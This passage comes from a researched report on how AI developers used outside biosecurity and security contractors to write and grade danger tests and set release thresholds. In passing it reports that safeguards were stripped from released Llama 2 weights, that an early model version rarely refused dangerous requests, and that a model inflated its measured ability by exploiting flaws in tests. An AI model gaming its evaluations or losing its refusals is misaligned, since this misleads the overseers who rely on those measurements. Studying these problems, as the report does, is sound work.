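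- **Critical:** it helps anyone at all create a known threat, enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or can do the whole job itself when connected to equipment.

OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was Medium or lower once safeguards were in place.

Google DeepMind was the last to announce its rules, in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, May 2024). A model reaches one of the *Frontier Safety Framework*'s two biology thresholds if it significantly enables a non-expert to develop known threats, and the other if it significantly enables someone with a doctorate or more to develop new ones. These thresholds are very close to the two halves of OpenAI's High level. Google cited OpenAI's framework and may have borrowed the division from it, but could also have arrived at it independently by thinking about who might misuse a model. The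 framework left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, though Google said it was already testing for them.

None of the biology thresholds includes a number, so whether a model has crossed one depends on how the reader interprets "substantially", "meaningfully" or "significantly". The developers were open about this. OpenAI called its levels "speculative", Google called its framework "exploratory", and Anthropic acknowledged disagreements about which threat models were right and how much extra risk mattered.

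Anthropic was far more exact about models that might copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. It published five sample tasks, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, and set the threshold at passing half the tasks. It developed this test in consultation with ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's testing team. Anthropic could be this exact partly because it had autonomy tasks it was willing to publish. Its biology tests were still in development, and publishing them would have been an information hazard.

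### How the rules defined dangerous hacking

Anthropic used the same general definition for hacking as for biology and expected to work with cyber experts on the details "in the near future". Google set two thresholds, one for a model that could fully automate attacks on poorly defended organisations and one for a model that could help an amateur carry out a severe attack, such as disrupting critical infrastructure.

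OpenAI again used four levels. A model would reach Medium if it made skilled attackers much more productive at key tasks, such as by more than doubling their speed. A High model could attack well-defended targets without human help, by either developing valuable exploits or following a detailed strategy from start to finish. The speed figure is the only number in any of the three developers' thresholds for biology or hacking.

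OpenAI's published tests did not measure how much time a model could save a professional. In the August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI reported how the model performed by itself on 172 capture-the-flag challenges. Given ten attempts at each, it solved 19% of the high-school-level challenges, none of the college-level ones and 1% of the professional-level ones, and OpenAI rated its cyber risk as Low. OpenAI had outlined a better test in its Preparedness Framework, which would compare how many flaws security professionals found with and without a model's help.

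### Whom the developers credited

Most of the outsiders the developers thanked were specialists in AI or computer security. Anthropic designed its commitments in the spirit of a framework that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and it thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice". Google named eight people who had developed its framework, along with their managers and other contributors. The only outside organisation it thanked was METR, formerly ARC Evals. OpenAI thanked no adviser but recognised other organisations for publishing similar policies.

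The basic design of the rules, in which dangerous abilities trigger stronger safeguards, therefore owed a good deal to a small non-profit. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic described its policy as protocols it was "unilaterally adopting", which was true in the sense that nobody had required it to adopt them.

Anthropic and Google also drew on outside work to prevent model theft. Anthropic based its security commitments on a then-forthcoming report by Sella Nevo of RAND, Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs and others, and Google matched its security levels to a RAND scale. Lahav was thus advising Anthropic on security about 17 months before the company credited Pattern Labs for its hacking tests.

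Gryphon influenced Anthropic's policy, although the company did not name the firm. As an example of a level 2 model, Anthropic described one that gives weapons information a search engine can't, but too unreliably to be useful. Amodei had described the results of the Gryphon project to senators in similar terms two months earlier. Anthropic also cited that project as part of the basis for its first decision under the rules, which placed its Claude 2 model at level 2.

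Gryphon probably also had a role in Anthropic's next steps. Anthropic wrote that it would define threat models and dangerous capabilities with "world-class biosecurity experts", through a written report and a series of workshops. Gryphon had held a series of such workshops for Anthropic by December 2023, probably as part of the same project.

OpenAI most likely based some of the made-up test results in its framework on its project with Gryphon, though it may have designed the study itself. In those examples, biologists with doctorates, and then students with some biology coursework, used either a search engine alone or a search engine and a model, and the trials measured accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI's study with Gryphon, published the month after the framework, had the same design and measures.

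### The tests behind OpenAI's ratings

OpenAI's 2024 system cards are the best public evidence of what outsiders and developers each contributed. OpenAI designed the biology questions and rubrics for GPT-4o with Gryphon because the firm had worked with dangerous agents "in a national security setting". OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer the questions with the internet, the ordinary GPT-4o or a research-only version of it. It rated the model's biological risk as Low.

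The card for o1, which OpenAI published that December, describes a much larger set of tests:

| Test | What outsiders supplied | Result for o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on five stages of an attack | Gryphon helped write the questions and rubrics | Good on four stages, poor on the initial idea |
| Comparison with experts' answers | Same questions; 46 biologists judged | Judges preferred o1's accuracy 75% of the time |
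| Experts answering with o1's help | Same questions; six biologists took part | All six found it significantly useful |
| Virology troubleshooting | SecureBio supplied 350 questions | 59% correct |
| Correcting laboratory procedures | FutureHouse, a research organisation, wrote the original 108 questions | Below the median of 19 scientists |
| BioLP-Bench, on similar problems | Already published | 33–34%, compared with 38.4% for experts |
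| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | Gryphon helped create the questions | Above the median expert |
| Tacit knowledge, open-ended | 50 questions from scientists whom Gryphon found | At least 11 points above GPT-4o |
| Designing new weapons | Signature Science wrote and rated the scenarios | 22 Medium, 12 Low |
| Using biological software and websites | Ranger, a software-testing company, built a browser tool | Could not yet automate the work |

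Gryphon contributed to half of these tests. Its most distinctive contribution was probably the material on tacit knowledge, which an AI company could not have collected by reading. For the multiple-choice set, Gryphon and OpenAI looked for facts that a person could learn only by knowing people in the field or by trying a procedure. For the open-ended set, virologists and molecular biologists described problems they had solved in their own careers, choosing ones that were not widely known.

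Outsiders also supplied the human scores that OpenAI compared its models against. The 46 biologists compared o1's answers with ones that experts had written using only the internet in the GPT-4o trial. OpenAI picked each expert answer at random from the three best for that question, so o1's answers were compared with good expert answers rather than average ones. The biologists still preferred o1's answers for accuracy, clarity and ease of use in a laboratory.

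OpenAI's software did most of the grading, using a rubric that Gryphon had helped write. An earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, marked the long written answers. OpenAI checked the model's marks against those of a biosecurity expert, whose employer it did not name, and adjusted the rubric and the automatic grader in response.

Good test scores did not automatically lead to a higher risk rating. OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low even though it did better than a typical expert on tacit-knowledge questions, which were meant to test a bottleneck for attackers. GPT-4o got 69% in August, when OpenAI took its most common answer over ten attempts. In comparison scores OpenAI published in December, the median expert got 57%, and the experts' consensus answers were right 80% of the time. OpenAI rated o1 Medium after a broader set of tests, because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological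 threat.

Both ratings may have been right, since answering a multiple-choice test is very different from building a weapon. But OpenAI's staff had to decide how much each result mattered. Its Preparedness team matched test results to possible risk levels, and its Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from across the company, reviewed the evidence and chose the rating. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the group evaluated both the thresholds and the risk levels.

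### Signature Science and the line between Medium and High

Signature Science, a contractor that does national-security work in the life sciences, came closest to applying OpenAI's rules itself. Its biosecurity and chemistry experts wrote 34 scenarios to test whether a research-only version of o1 could help create new chemical or biological threats. They rated each conversation on OpenAI's four risk levels, with 22 of the 34 rated Medium and none High or Critical. The model was good at summarising published research on new and modified threats, but the experts found no significant uplift in designing a new threat that would work.

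This question mattered because enabling an expert to develop a new threat was one of the two ways for a model to reach High. If OpenAI had accepted a High rating, its rules would have prevented it from releasing o1 until safeguards brought the risk down to Medium. The Safety Advisory Group could have overruled the firm's experts, but it would have needed a reason to reject the judgement of specialists OpenAI had hired for this purpose.

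The exercise had no control group, so it still rested on expert opinion. OpenAI's description leaves out how many experts took part and whether more than one rated each scenario.

OpenAI kept control of the definitions in a similar exercise on radiological and nuclear weapons, which it described in more detail. A senior member of its national security team found nine experts with industry and government experience. OpenAI trained them to use its risk levels and tested their understanding with a 20-question quiz. The experts then held 42 conversations with a research-only o1. After review, 32 of these had a Low rating and 10 had a Medium rating.

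Experts first rated four of the conversations High. OpenAI sent every High rating to additional experts, who lowered all four. It did not describe any such check on Low ratings. Checking only the High ratings can correct an expert who exaggerates the danger but not one who misses it, so it tends to lower the overall result. The additional experts may well have been right about all four conversations, but a fair check would also have sampled the Low ratings.

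Jake Hecla, the nuclear engineer who had helped test GPT-4, wrote all of OpenAI's multiple-choice nuclear questions, 309 in two sets. He was an outsider, by then a fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. OpenAI acknowledged that it had used no classified information and said that a comprehensive test would need the help of the US Department of Energy.

### What Google DeepMind disclosed

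Google's documents reveal much less about who wrote its biology tests. *Gemini*, the company's report on its first Gemini models, describes an assessment process run mostly by employees. A Google DeepMind team assessed each model's likely effects, drawing partly on outside expertise, and an internal council reviewed the assessments. People outside the model's development team ran the tests Google used for governance, on questions the developers could not see. This gives some protection against developers judging their own model, but the testers still worked for Google.

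Unnamed outside groups also tested Gemini for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They could prompt the model with its safety filters on, but couldn't examine its workings. Such a test can show what an ordinary user might get out of Gemini, but not whether a model has reached one of Google's thresholds, because Google defined these to include any ability that someone could foreseeably bring out with further training or better tools.

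Google later used its own question set for at least one model, Gemma 3. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes an "internal dataset" of multiple-choice questions on biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For chemistry, Google used a method developed by Macknight and colleagues. It found little knowledge of these subjects in Gemma 3. Multiple-choice questions can be marked without an expert, but someone has to know the right answers beforehand, and Google did not say whether its own staff had written the biology questions.

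Google still needed specialists for its more capable models. *Gemini 2.5* describes tests by Google's staff and outside organisations, with domain experts assessing the open-ended answers. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any of its thresholds, but the model's hacking ability had improved enough that the company started testing it more often and sped up work on safeguards.

### Who supplied each part

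The table below covers tests for biological and related weapons risks, but not hacking. "Documented" means the developer or its contractor described the arrangement. "Inferred" means other evidence makes the arrangement likely, and "unknown" means neither applies. Anthropic's column combines its 2023 work with Gryphon and its 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's column covers GPT-4o and o1, and Google's covers models from 2023 to 2025.

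| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Shared with outside experts (documented) | In-house for known threats (inferred); Signature Science's scenarios for new ones (documented) | In-house (inferred) |
| Questions | Gryphon (documented) | Gryphon, SecureBio and others (documented) | Internal set (documented); authors unknown |
| Answers and rubric | Gryphon (inferred) | Gryphon with OpenAI (documented) | Unknown |
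| Grading | Outside biologists and software in 2023 (inferred); Deloitte in 2025 (documented) | Outside experts and an OpenAI model (documented) | Domain experts (documented); employers unknown |
| Human comparison scores | Recruited participants in 2025 (documented) | Recruited experts and novices (documented) | Unknown |
| Drawing out the model's abilities | In-house (documented) | In-house, with Ranger's browser tool (documented) | In-house (inferred) |
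| Threshold wording | In-house, drawing on Gryphon's findings (inferred) | In-house (inferred) | In-house (documented) |
| Release decision | In-house (documented) | In-house (documented) | In-house (inferred) |

Anthropic and OpenAI divided the work with outsiders in much the same way. Outsiders supplied most of the questions, correct answers and people, while the companies provided the models, set the definitions and made the decisions. Google may have done the same, but it disclosed too little to establish this. It had the resources to employ enough biologists to write its own questions, and its use of an internal question set is some evidence that it did.

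### The case that developers bought what mattered

A company can apply a risk threshold only if it can tell whether its model has crossed it. Without the o1 tests that used outside questions or scenarios, OpenAI would have had only the test of biological software and websites, on which the models mostly failed. That result alone would have given little reason to rate o1 above Low. OpenAI could have used public science tests instead, but those were also written by outsiders and weren't designed to find the points where an attacker gets stuck.

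AI developers have continued to need outside judgement well after the first contracts. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of attack plans that recruited 46 technical specialists and 32 people with operational expertise. At least two people from each group assessed every plan. Most of the technical specialists needed to have a doctorate in the relevant field, be close to finishing one, or have worked on CBRN weapons. Few AI companies have 78 such people on staff.

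Sensible thresholds are also hard to write without knowledge of the threats. Anthropic planned to settle the threat models first, then identify the capabilities that would make those threats worse, and then design the tests. If outside experts helped with the first two steps, as Anthropic said they would, they helped decide what the vague wording of its policy meant in practice.

### The case that the knowledge was in-house

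Outsiders who know a threat well may still misjudge a model. When METR tested an early version of o1 on general computer tasks with a simple set-up, it seemed worse than a model already on the market. After METR adapted the set-up, o1 did about as well as people given two hours per task. METR still thought around 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, often because o1 did not use the supplied tools correctly. METR lacked information about the tool formats OpenAI had used in training. This was not a weapons test, but a biosecurity firm without the developer's help would have the same problem and less experience of solving it.

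The developers also kept the final say. OpenAI's leaders made the decisions, its board could reverse them, and the Safety Advisory Group could not block them. OpenAI promised to have independent third parties audit its test results, but in its worked examples it added the condition "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". Google said it would explore how to involve independent third parties. Anthropic suggested outside audits only for level 4, which it had not yet defined. All three sets of rules have since changed. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) was the third version, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on external review, including how to select the reviewers.

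In RAND's 2024 report on attack planning, Mouton and colleagues placed much of the specialised knowledge for assessing AI threats within the companies. They were comparing the companies with governments and the public, and complained that outsiders could not tell whether the technology was being used for harm. They did not compare the companies with their contractors, so the report doesn't settle how much of the rules came from in-house staff. Their own study illustrates the difference, because RAND needed the companies for access to the models but went to Gryphon for many of its researchers.

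RAND's statement could also be true if developers had bought much of what they knew. Once Gryphon had delivered its questions and findings to Anthropic, the company held that knowledge and the public could not see it. RAND was describing who held the knowledge in 2024, not who had produced it.

### Where the two claims overlap

For most parts of a test, the two claims do not conflict, because a developer can buy the test questions and still write its own rules. The claims overlap in the threat model and in deciding whether a model has crossed a vaguely worded threshold, which takes knowledge of both the weapon and the model.

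Anthropic and outside experts shared that work in the decision about Claude Opus 4. By then the company had narrowed its threshold to models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background obtain, produce or use such weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes consultations with biosecurity specialists as "key" to the threat modelling that the company's rules required. The specialists came from SecureBio, Deloitte (which had bought Gryphon's business in 2024) and elsewhere.

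In these consultations, the specialists stressed that a model would add to the danger mainly by helping someone repeatedly over a long period. Anthropic therefore designed its new filters to prevent sustained help, and accepted that they might let through single facts that anyone could look up.

Outsiders also helped raise concerns about Opus 4. Some external red teamers reported that it "performed qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested", and Anthropic's own tests showed clear improvement over the previous model. Neither result proved that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic reserved the right to remove the stronger safeguards if it found the model did not need them.

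## Did developers replace the contractors with their own staff?

By 2025 AI developers were hiring their own biosecurity specialists, but they still relied on outside experts. They could check smaller models without new help, using tests they had already acquired. For their most capable models, they needed people to judge abilities that no existing test covered.

### What a developer could keep

A developer that has bought a danger test can reuse its questions, answers, rubric, grading software and human comparison scores at little cost. Anthropic did this with Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model it released in October 2026. Because the model was not at the frontier, Anthropic (2026) used only automated tests, without human experts or participants, to check whether it could help with chemical and biological weapons. For novel weapons, the company reasoned that Haiku 5.5 could not have reached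 the threshold because it was much less capable than larger models that had not reached it, an inference that depends on how well those larger models were tested.

Claude Mythos 5.1 did modestly better than its predecessors on Anthropic's automated tests for novel weapons, but the company concluded that the model fell short of the threshold because expert red teaming had found weak ideas and poor strategic judgement. MCNAIR found that most of Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 depended on tests with people. The problems with Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, included misrepresenting scientific papers after relying on their abstracts and making errors that users from other fields did not notice. A rubric only covers mistakes its author thought of, so it could easily have missed some of these.

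Anthropic's definition of the threshold makes it hard to avoid using outside experts. According to its system card for Mythos 5.1, a model reaches the threshold by "functionally replacing rare expert talent", and the obvious people to judge that are rare experts. In June 2026, Anthropic also described this judgement as "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for previous models.

A developer that owns its test questions may still need experts to mark the answers. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 1,010 questions about bacterial threats written by two small firms, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group. The questions are open-ended and come without model answers, which makes them safer to share but means software cannot mark the responses. In a trial run, 15 specialists in microbiology,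 biodefence or covert operations rated 942 answers from one model. Each specialist scored roughly 200 to 400 answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, danger and how likely a user would be to accept them. A developer that adopted this test would need experts to mark a new set of answers for every new model.

OpenAI avoided most of that cost for o1 by using an automatic grader with a rubric that Gryphon had helped write. This approach works well when specialists can predict what a good answer looks like, but less well for a model that might propose something new.

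### The specialists they hired

In July 2023 Anthropic was recruiting technical researchers for its red team. By early 2025 it also wanted biologists. It advertised for a *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (CBRN, Biosecurity)* at $315,000 to $340,000 a year. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Applicants needed the ability to write good software and either an advanced degree in biology or significant professional experience of biological research. Hands-on laboratory experience in molecular biology was an advantage but not required.

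Two of the duties in the advertisement, developing threat models and studying biosecurity research to "establish thresholds of concern", had involved outsiders in 2023. But the new scientist would also work with external partners on new tests and prepare briefings on the results of tests run with outside research groups. Anthropic apparently wanted someone who could direct outside specialists and understand their work, as well as do some of it.

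The evidence about OpenAI is less direct. OpenAI credited one employee, Sarah Shoker, with the national-security red teaming of GPT-4, and it set up its Preparedness team in 2023. Its paper *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes testing a model's abilities early and regularly while it is still in training. That would be impractical if a contractor had to attend every time, so OpenAI's own staff must have been able to run the tests by then. The company also used people with master's degrees and doctorates in biology to create and check its test data, but it called them "human trainers" and didn't specify whether they were employees.

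Google DeepMind relied more than OpenAI or Anthropic on tests that need no specialist to grade them. Ho and Berg (2025) compared developers' published biology tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI. Automatically graded question sets made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's tests, compared with 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. But outsiders had written much of the content of those tests. Of the three public question sets that developers used most often, one came from SecureBio and another from FutureHouse.

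### SecureBio's origins at MIT

SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit that supplied virology questions for o1, developed alongside the research group of Kevin Esvelt, an associate professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The two were hard to tell apart at first. When SecureBio sent the US standards agency its comments on President Biden's AI order, Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan signed them with their MIT job titles. Esvelt's group also ran two early studies of whether chatbots could help someone start a pandemic.

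The first took place in an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha et al., 2023) describes how three groups of three or four people, none with graduate training in science, spent an hour questioning GPT-4 and other chatbots. The chatbots refused only occasionally, and they suggested four viruses, outlined how someone might obtain them and pointed to published laboratory instructions.

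Soice and colleagues acknowledged that this was a classroom exercise without detailed records. The students had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics, and they could use search engines. Nobody worked without a chatbot, so the exercise could not measure uplift. Soice and colleagues nevertheless concluded that models would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training. That conclusion went well beyond what an hour of questions and answers could show. In a later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, few novices finished even the harmless core tasks, although many had much better models.

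The second study was about what would happen if a developer published its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights can run the model privately and alter it. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon with 17 participants, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. Five of the paper's nine authors, including Esvelt, listed affiliations with both MIT and SecureBio.

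The participants had one to three hours to find out how to obtain a virus that had caused a past pandemic. The organisers chose one that would probably not spread today, because most people have some immunity to its descendants. Participants questioned two versions of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had released. One was Meta's own version. Outside developers had removed the safeguards from the other, nicknamed "Spicy", and the MIT team had trained it further on virology papers.

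Participants had instructions to be open about their pretended malicious intentions. This imitated a future model with near-perfect safeguards, because even Llama 2, with its imperfect safeguards, would refuse such blatant requests. Meta's version almost always did refuse, while the Spicy version nearly always tried to help. No participant got all the necessary information, though one came very close. The organisers then checked the missing pieces and found that the Spicy model could supply each one when asked the right question. It also invented facts and references, which wasted a lot of the participants' time.

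Gopal and colleagues had good evidence that safeguards offer little protection once a model's weights are public. Removing the safeguards had cost about $200, while training the model had cost millions. Their evidence that the model helped anyone was much weaker, because they did not test a group that had only the web. RAND's exercise that summer did include web-only teams, and it measured no benefit from two other models.

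Soice and colleagues had also made two proposals that SecureBio later put into practice with developers. They wanted third parties skilled in assessing catastrophic biological risks to test every new model larger than GPT-3 before its release. They also suggested removing the most dangerous papers from training data, and estimated that leaving out less than 1% of the publications in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, would eliminate nearly all the risk. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that by 2025 SecureBio was assessing models for frontier developers before release. SecureBio also provided lists of dangerous topics that developers used to filter the training data of several models.

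### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. SecureBio made the test with the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and a Brazilian university. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, often with a picture, and asks for the cause or the next step.

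According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the team recruited virologists for the test by email and at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology. The virologists needed at least a year of graduate-level research experience and had nearly six on average. They contributed more than 500 questions from their own work, with 68 people taking part. (AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives 57, perhaps because some contributors' questions were all dropped.) Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, and neither they nor the writers knew who the other was. SecureBio dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. It also left out a small part of virology that it considered too hazardous.

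To get a human score for comparison, SecureBio gave virologists questions matched to their declared specialities. The virologists averaged 22.1%. Chow reported early model scores for TIME in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. The score for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's system card.

| Test-taker | Released or tested | Score |
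|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialities | | 22.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 26.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | October 2024 | 33.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | About 61% |

Small differences between models may mean little, because the testers did not all use the same settings, but the upward trend is clear. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the virologists on matching questions, and GPT-5.5 beat all of them.

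Virologists could score 22.1% and still usually be right about their own experiments, because the marking is strict. In the multiple-response format that SecureBio uses for such tests, a test-taker must select every correct answer. Someone with a 75% chance of judging each of five statements correctly would get the whole question right about 24% of the time (0.75^5), if the mistakes were independent. The answer key is also a consensus among several virologists, and SecureBio found that individuals matched it less often than expected.

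A model is trained on the work of hundreds of specialists, and SecureBio thought a model's high score might reflect this "wisdom of the crowd". A group of experts might therefore be a fairer comparison than one expert working alone. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $37,000 grant to measure how well such a group does.

Ho and Berg nevertheless thought the test was substantially more informative about biological risk than the other two popular question sets, because it covers tacit knowledge that someone working with viruses would need. They were still sceptical that any multiple-choice score could establish uplift. SecureBio itself pointed out that the test does not measure danger directly, because it covers only standard techniques that researchers use for beneficial work.

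### Who was still working for developers in 2025 and 2026

SecureBio's AI team tripled in size in 2025. It licensed its tests to several frontier developers, measured how well human experts did on tests and checked the quality of other tests. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI cited its work in their system cards or risk policies. Mueller and Donoughe described the year as a shift from "bespoke projects" towards something more like an ecosystem.

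SecureBio's 2026 reports on OpenAI's models show what the work involved. SecureBio had access to two early versions of GPT-5.5 for a week in April. It ran four sets of knowledge questions and two sets of tasks in which the model used biological software. Three of its staff, who all had doctorates and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, also spent about 22 hours questioning the model by hand. That is far less than the 150 hours Anthropic's experts spent in 2023, but by 2026 software did most of the testing.

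Human testers still found things that test scores alone would not have revealed. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a model that outscored every human expert on each set of knowledge questions. SecureBio's scientists found that it gave experts meaningful help on tasks with both beneficial and harmful uses, but that its judgement was limited enough that they had to step in.

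Anthropic used some of the same suppliers. According to *SecureBio*, a note in the same set on the Mythos Preview card, SecureBio worked with Deloitte and Signature Science on long virology tasks and helped develop two other automated tests. Two experts in defence against chemical weapons also put questions to the model, and thought it would make a user more productive but could not produce new insights. In another system card, Anthropic lists red teaming with CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

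Deloitte, which had bought Gryphon's business, continued a relationship that Gryphon had begun. Stephen Turner, a data scientist who spent many years at Signature Science, recalled that "the badge said industry but the work was for the US government". Turner (2026), *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, still lists the company among the groups studying AI and biosecurity. For hacking, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a similar outside assessment of an OpenAI model in 2026.

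### Why developers kept going back

Models kept passing the old tests. By June 2025, Ho and Berg judged that models had largely mastered two of the three most popular question sets, all but the Virology Capabilities Test. That December, Cai (2025) described many biology tests as "pretty much saturated" in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, and said that going beyond the level of human experts would need new tools. On the long virology tasks in the Mythos Preview card, models scored between 0.79 and 1.00, which leaves little room to detect improvement.

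SecureBio responded with a harder test, World-Class Biology, whose 96 questions cover knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Few developers could staff a team with these specialists, because each knows only a small part of the field. Even this test may soon be too easy, as GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it.

Models can also score well without the ability being tested, either because the questions leaked into their training data or because the wording gives away the right option. SecureBio made a second version of the Virology Capabilities Test that is harder to pass by such shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions. If the two versions are equally difficult, shortcuts contributed little to that model's score, though checking this required the second version.

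The answers may become unreliable too. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which different models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer. A developer that has only the question and the answer cannot tell whether the models or the experts are wrong, so it has to ask a virologist, and perhaps several.

Few people, even outside the companies, had all the necessary skills. In June 2025 OpenAI said that most experts at breaking through a model's safeguards know too little biology to judge whether its output is harmful, while most biologists have little experience of attacking models. OpenAI therefore put the two groups together in teams for its most sophisticated tests. Hiring could solve this problem eventually, but a company would need both kinds of specialist in several fields.

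Outsiders also make a developer's results easier to believe. Ho and Berg argued that companies have an incentive to test too little or to understate what they find, because a worrying result may require them to add safeguards that slow them down. Hiring skilled biologists does not remove that incentive, since they are still the company's employees. Readers might reasonably put more trust in an assessment by SecureBio, RAND or a government institute.

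### How much had moved inside

Outsiders had arguably become less important by 2026, even though more of them were working. Developers still set the thresholds and made the release decisions.

OpenAI had also changed the kind of help it asked for. It says experts on biosecurity, bioweapons and bioterrorism helped shape its threat model, tests and usage policies "early on". By June 2025 it was describing domain experts mainly as people who tried to defeat its safeguards. If that description is complete, the experts' role had shifted from helping decide which threats to worry about to checking work that OpenAI's staff had designed.

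Developers probably also ran some of the most sensitive tests in-house, though outsiders cannot easily confirm it. Ho and Berg found that developers published very little about tests other than the public question sets. They thought the need to protect dangerous information explained only part of this, because companies also left out harmless details such as who had done the red teaming. They suggested that one reason to keep tests in-house is that involving a third party takes coordination.

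SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is the best evidence that outside experts were still useful. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the team received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and also protects them with separate filters. With the filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests in one test of dangerous tasks, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request.

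Less than a month before release, OpenAI's staff handed over a model with a weakened second line of defence, and an outside team noticed within days. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. OpenAI might have found the problem without help, and the public may never have been at risk from it, because the versions with all their safeguards refused every request throughout.

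## Can the findings be trusted when the developer pays the tester?

Readers have good reason to be careful with paid tests, mainly because of what developers leave out when they report them. The main published criticisms include several cases of developers publishing scores without the information readers need to interpret them, but no case of a contracted expert changing a finding to please a client.

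### How payment and access could bias a finding

A developer can influence a result without asking anyone to lie, because it chooses the firm and honest firms disagree. Suppose four firms would rate the danger of the same model at 3, 4, 5 and 6 out of 10. The average is 4.5, but a developer that always rehires the firm with the lowest rating will publish a 3. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, point out that the tobacco industry selectively funded scientists who were on its side. They offer this as a warning and do not accuse AI developers of doing the same.

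The developer may also control the questions and the marking. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, objected to a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Buying questions from a firm like Gryphon partly addresses this, but the developer still decides which questions to use and what score counts as worrying.

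Time and computing power also matter. In guidance for outside testers, OpenAI described a British government test of hacking ability in which testers raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. The model's performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the upper limit. An honest tester using the lower limit would have reported a weaker model. Mistakes can also exaggerate a model's ability. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then cut the estimate to about 6 hours after discarding successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the tests.

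Finally, the developer can control what the tester publishes. In contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025, confidential information includes the output of unreleased models and any work an assessor produces using them. Assessors can use their work for non-commercial research but need written approval to publish it. OpenAI says it checks drafts for confidentiality and accuracy. Those are reasonable grounds, but the excerpts don't limit OpenAI to them. The public sees the reports OpenAI approved and can't tell whether it turned any down.

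OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It promises that no payment depends on the result, which removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results. But a firm that hopes for another contract still has a reason to please its client.

### Reassurance and alarm

Developers usually gain from a reassuring result, because a worrying one may delay a release or require expensive safeguards. But the people they hire may gain from a worrying one. A biosecurity firm that finds a serious threat gives its client a reason to order more tests, and a foundation set up to prevent catastrophes can more easily justify its grants if catastrophes look likely.

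Some critics think developers also benefit from alarm about AI. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon describes a suspicion that AI companies talk about the end of civilisation to distract policymakers from privacy, bias and copyright. Rules on those subjects could cost the companies money much sooner.

Two attack-planning studies from January 2024 fit poorly with the idea that testers find whatever their funders want. OpenAI's study with Gryphon measured a small benefit from using models, while RAND's study, which donors helped fund, found none. If funding determined results, RAND's study should have been the more alarming one. Both organisations described their results in more reassuring terms than such small samples justified. These are only two studies, with different designs, so they can't settle whether funding determines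 results.

The clearest sign of a bias towards alarm is in how people described the results. Casagrande, the head of Gryphon, told senators that RAND's exercise had shown a significant benefit in planning operations, though RAND did not report this. There are innocent explanations, but his firm also had a commercial interest in the threat.

### The o1-preview system card

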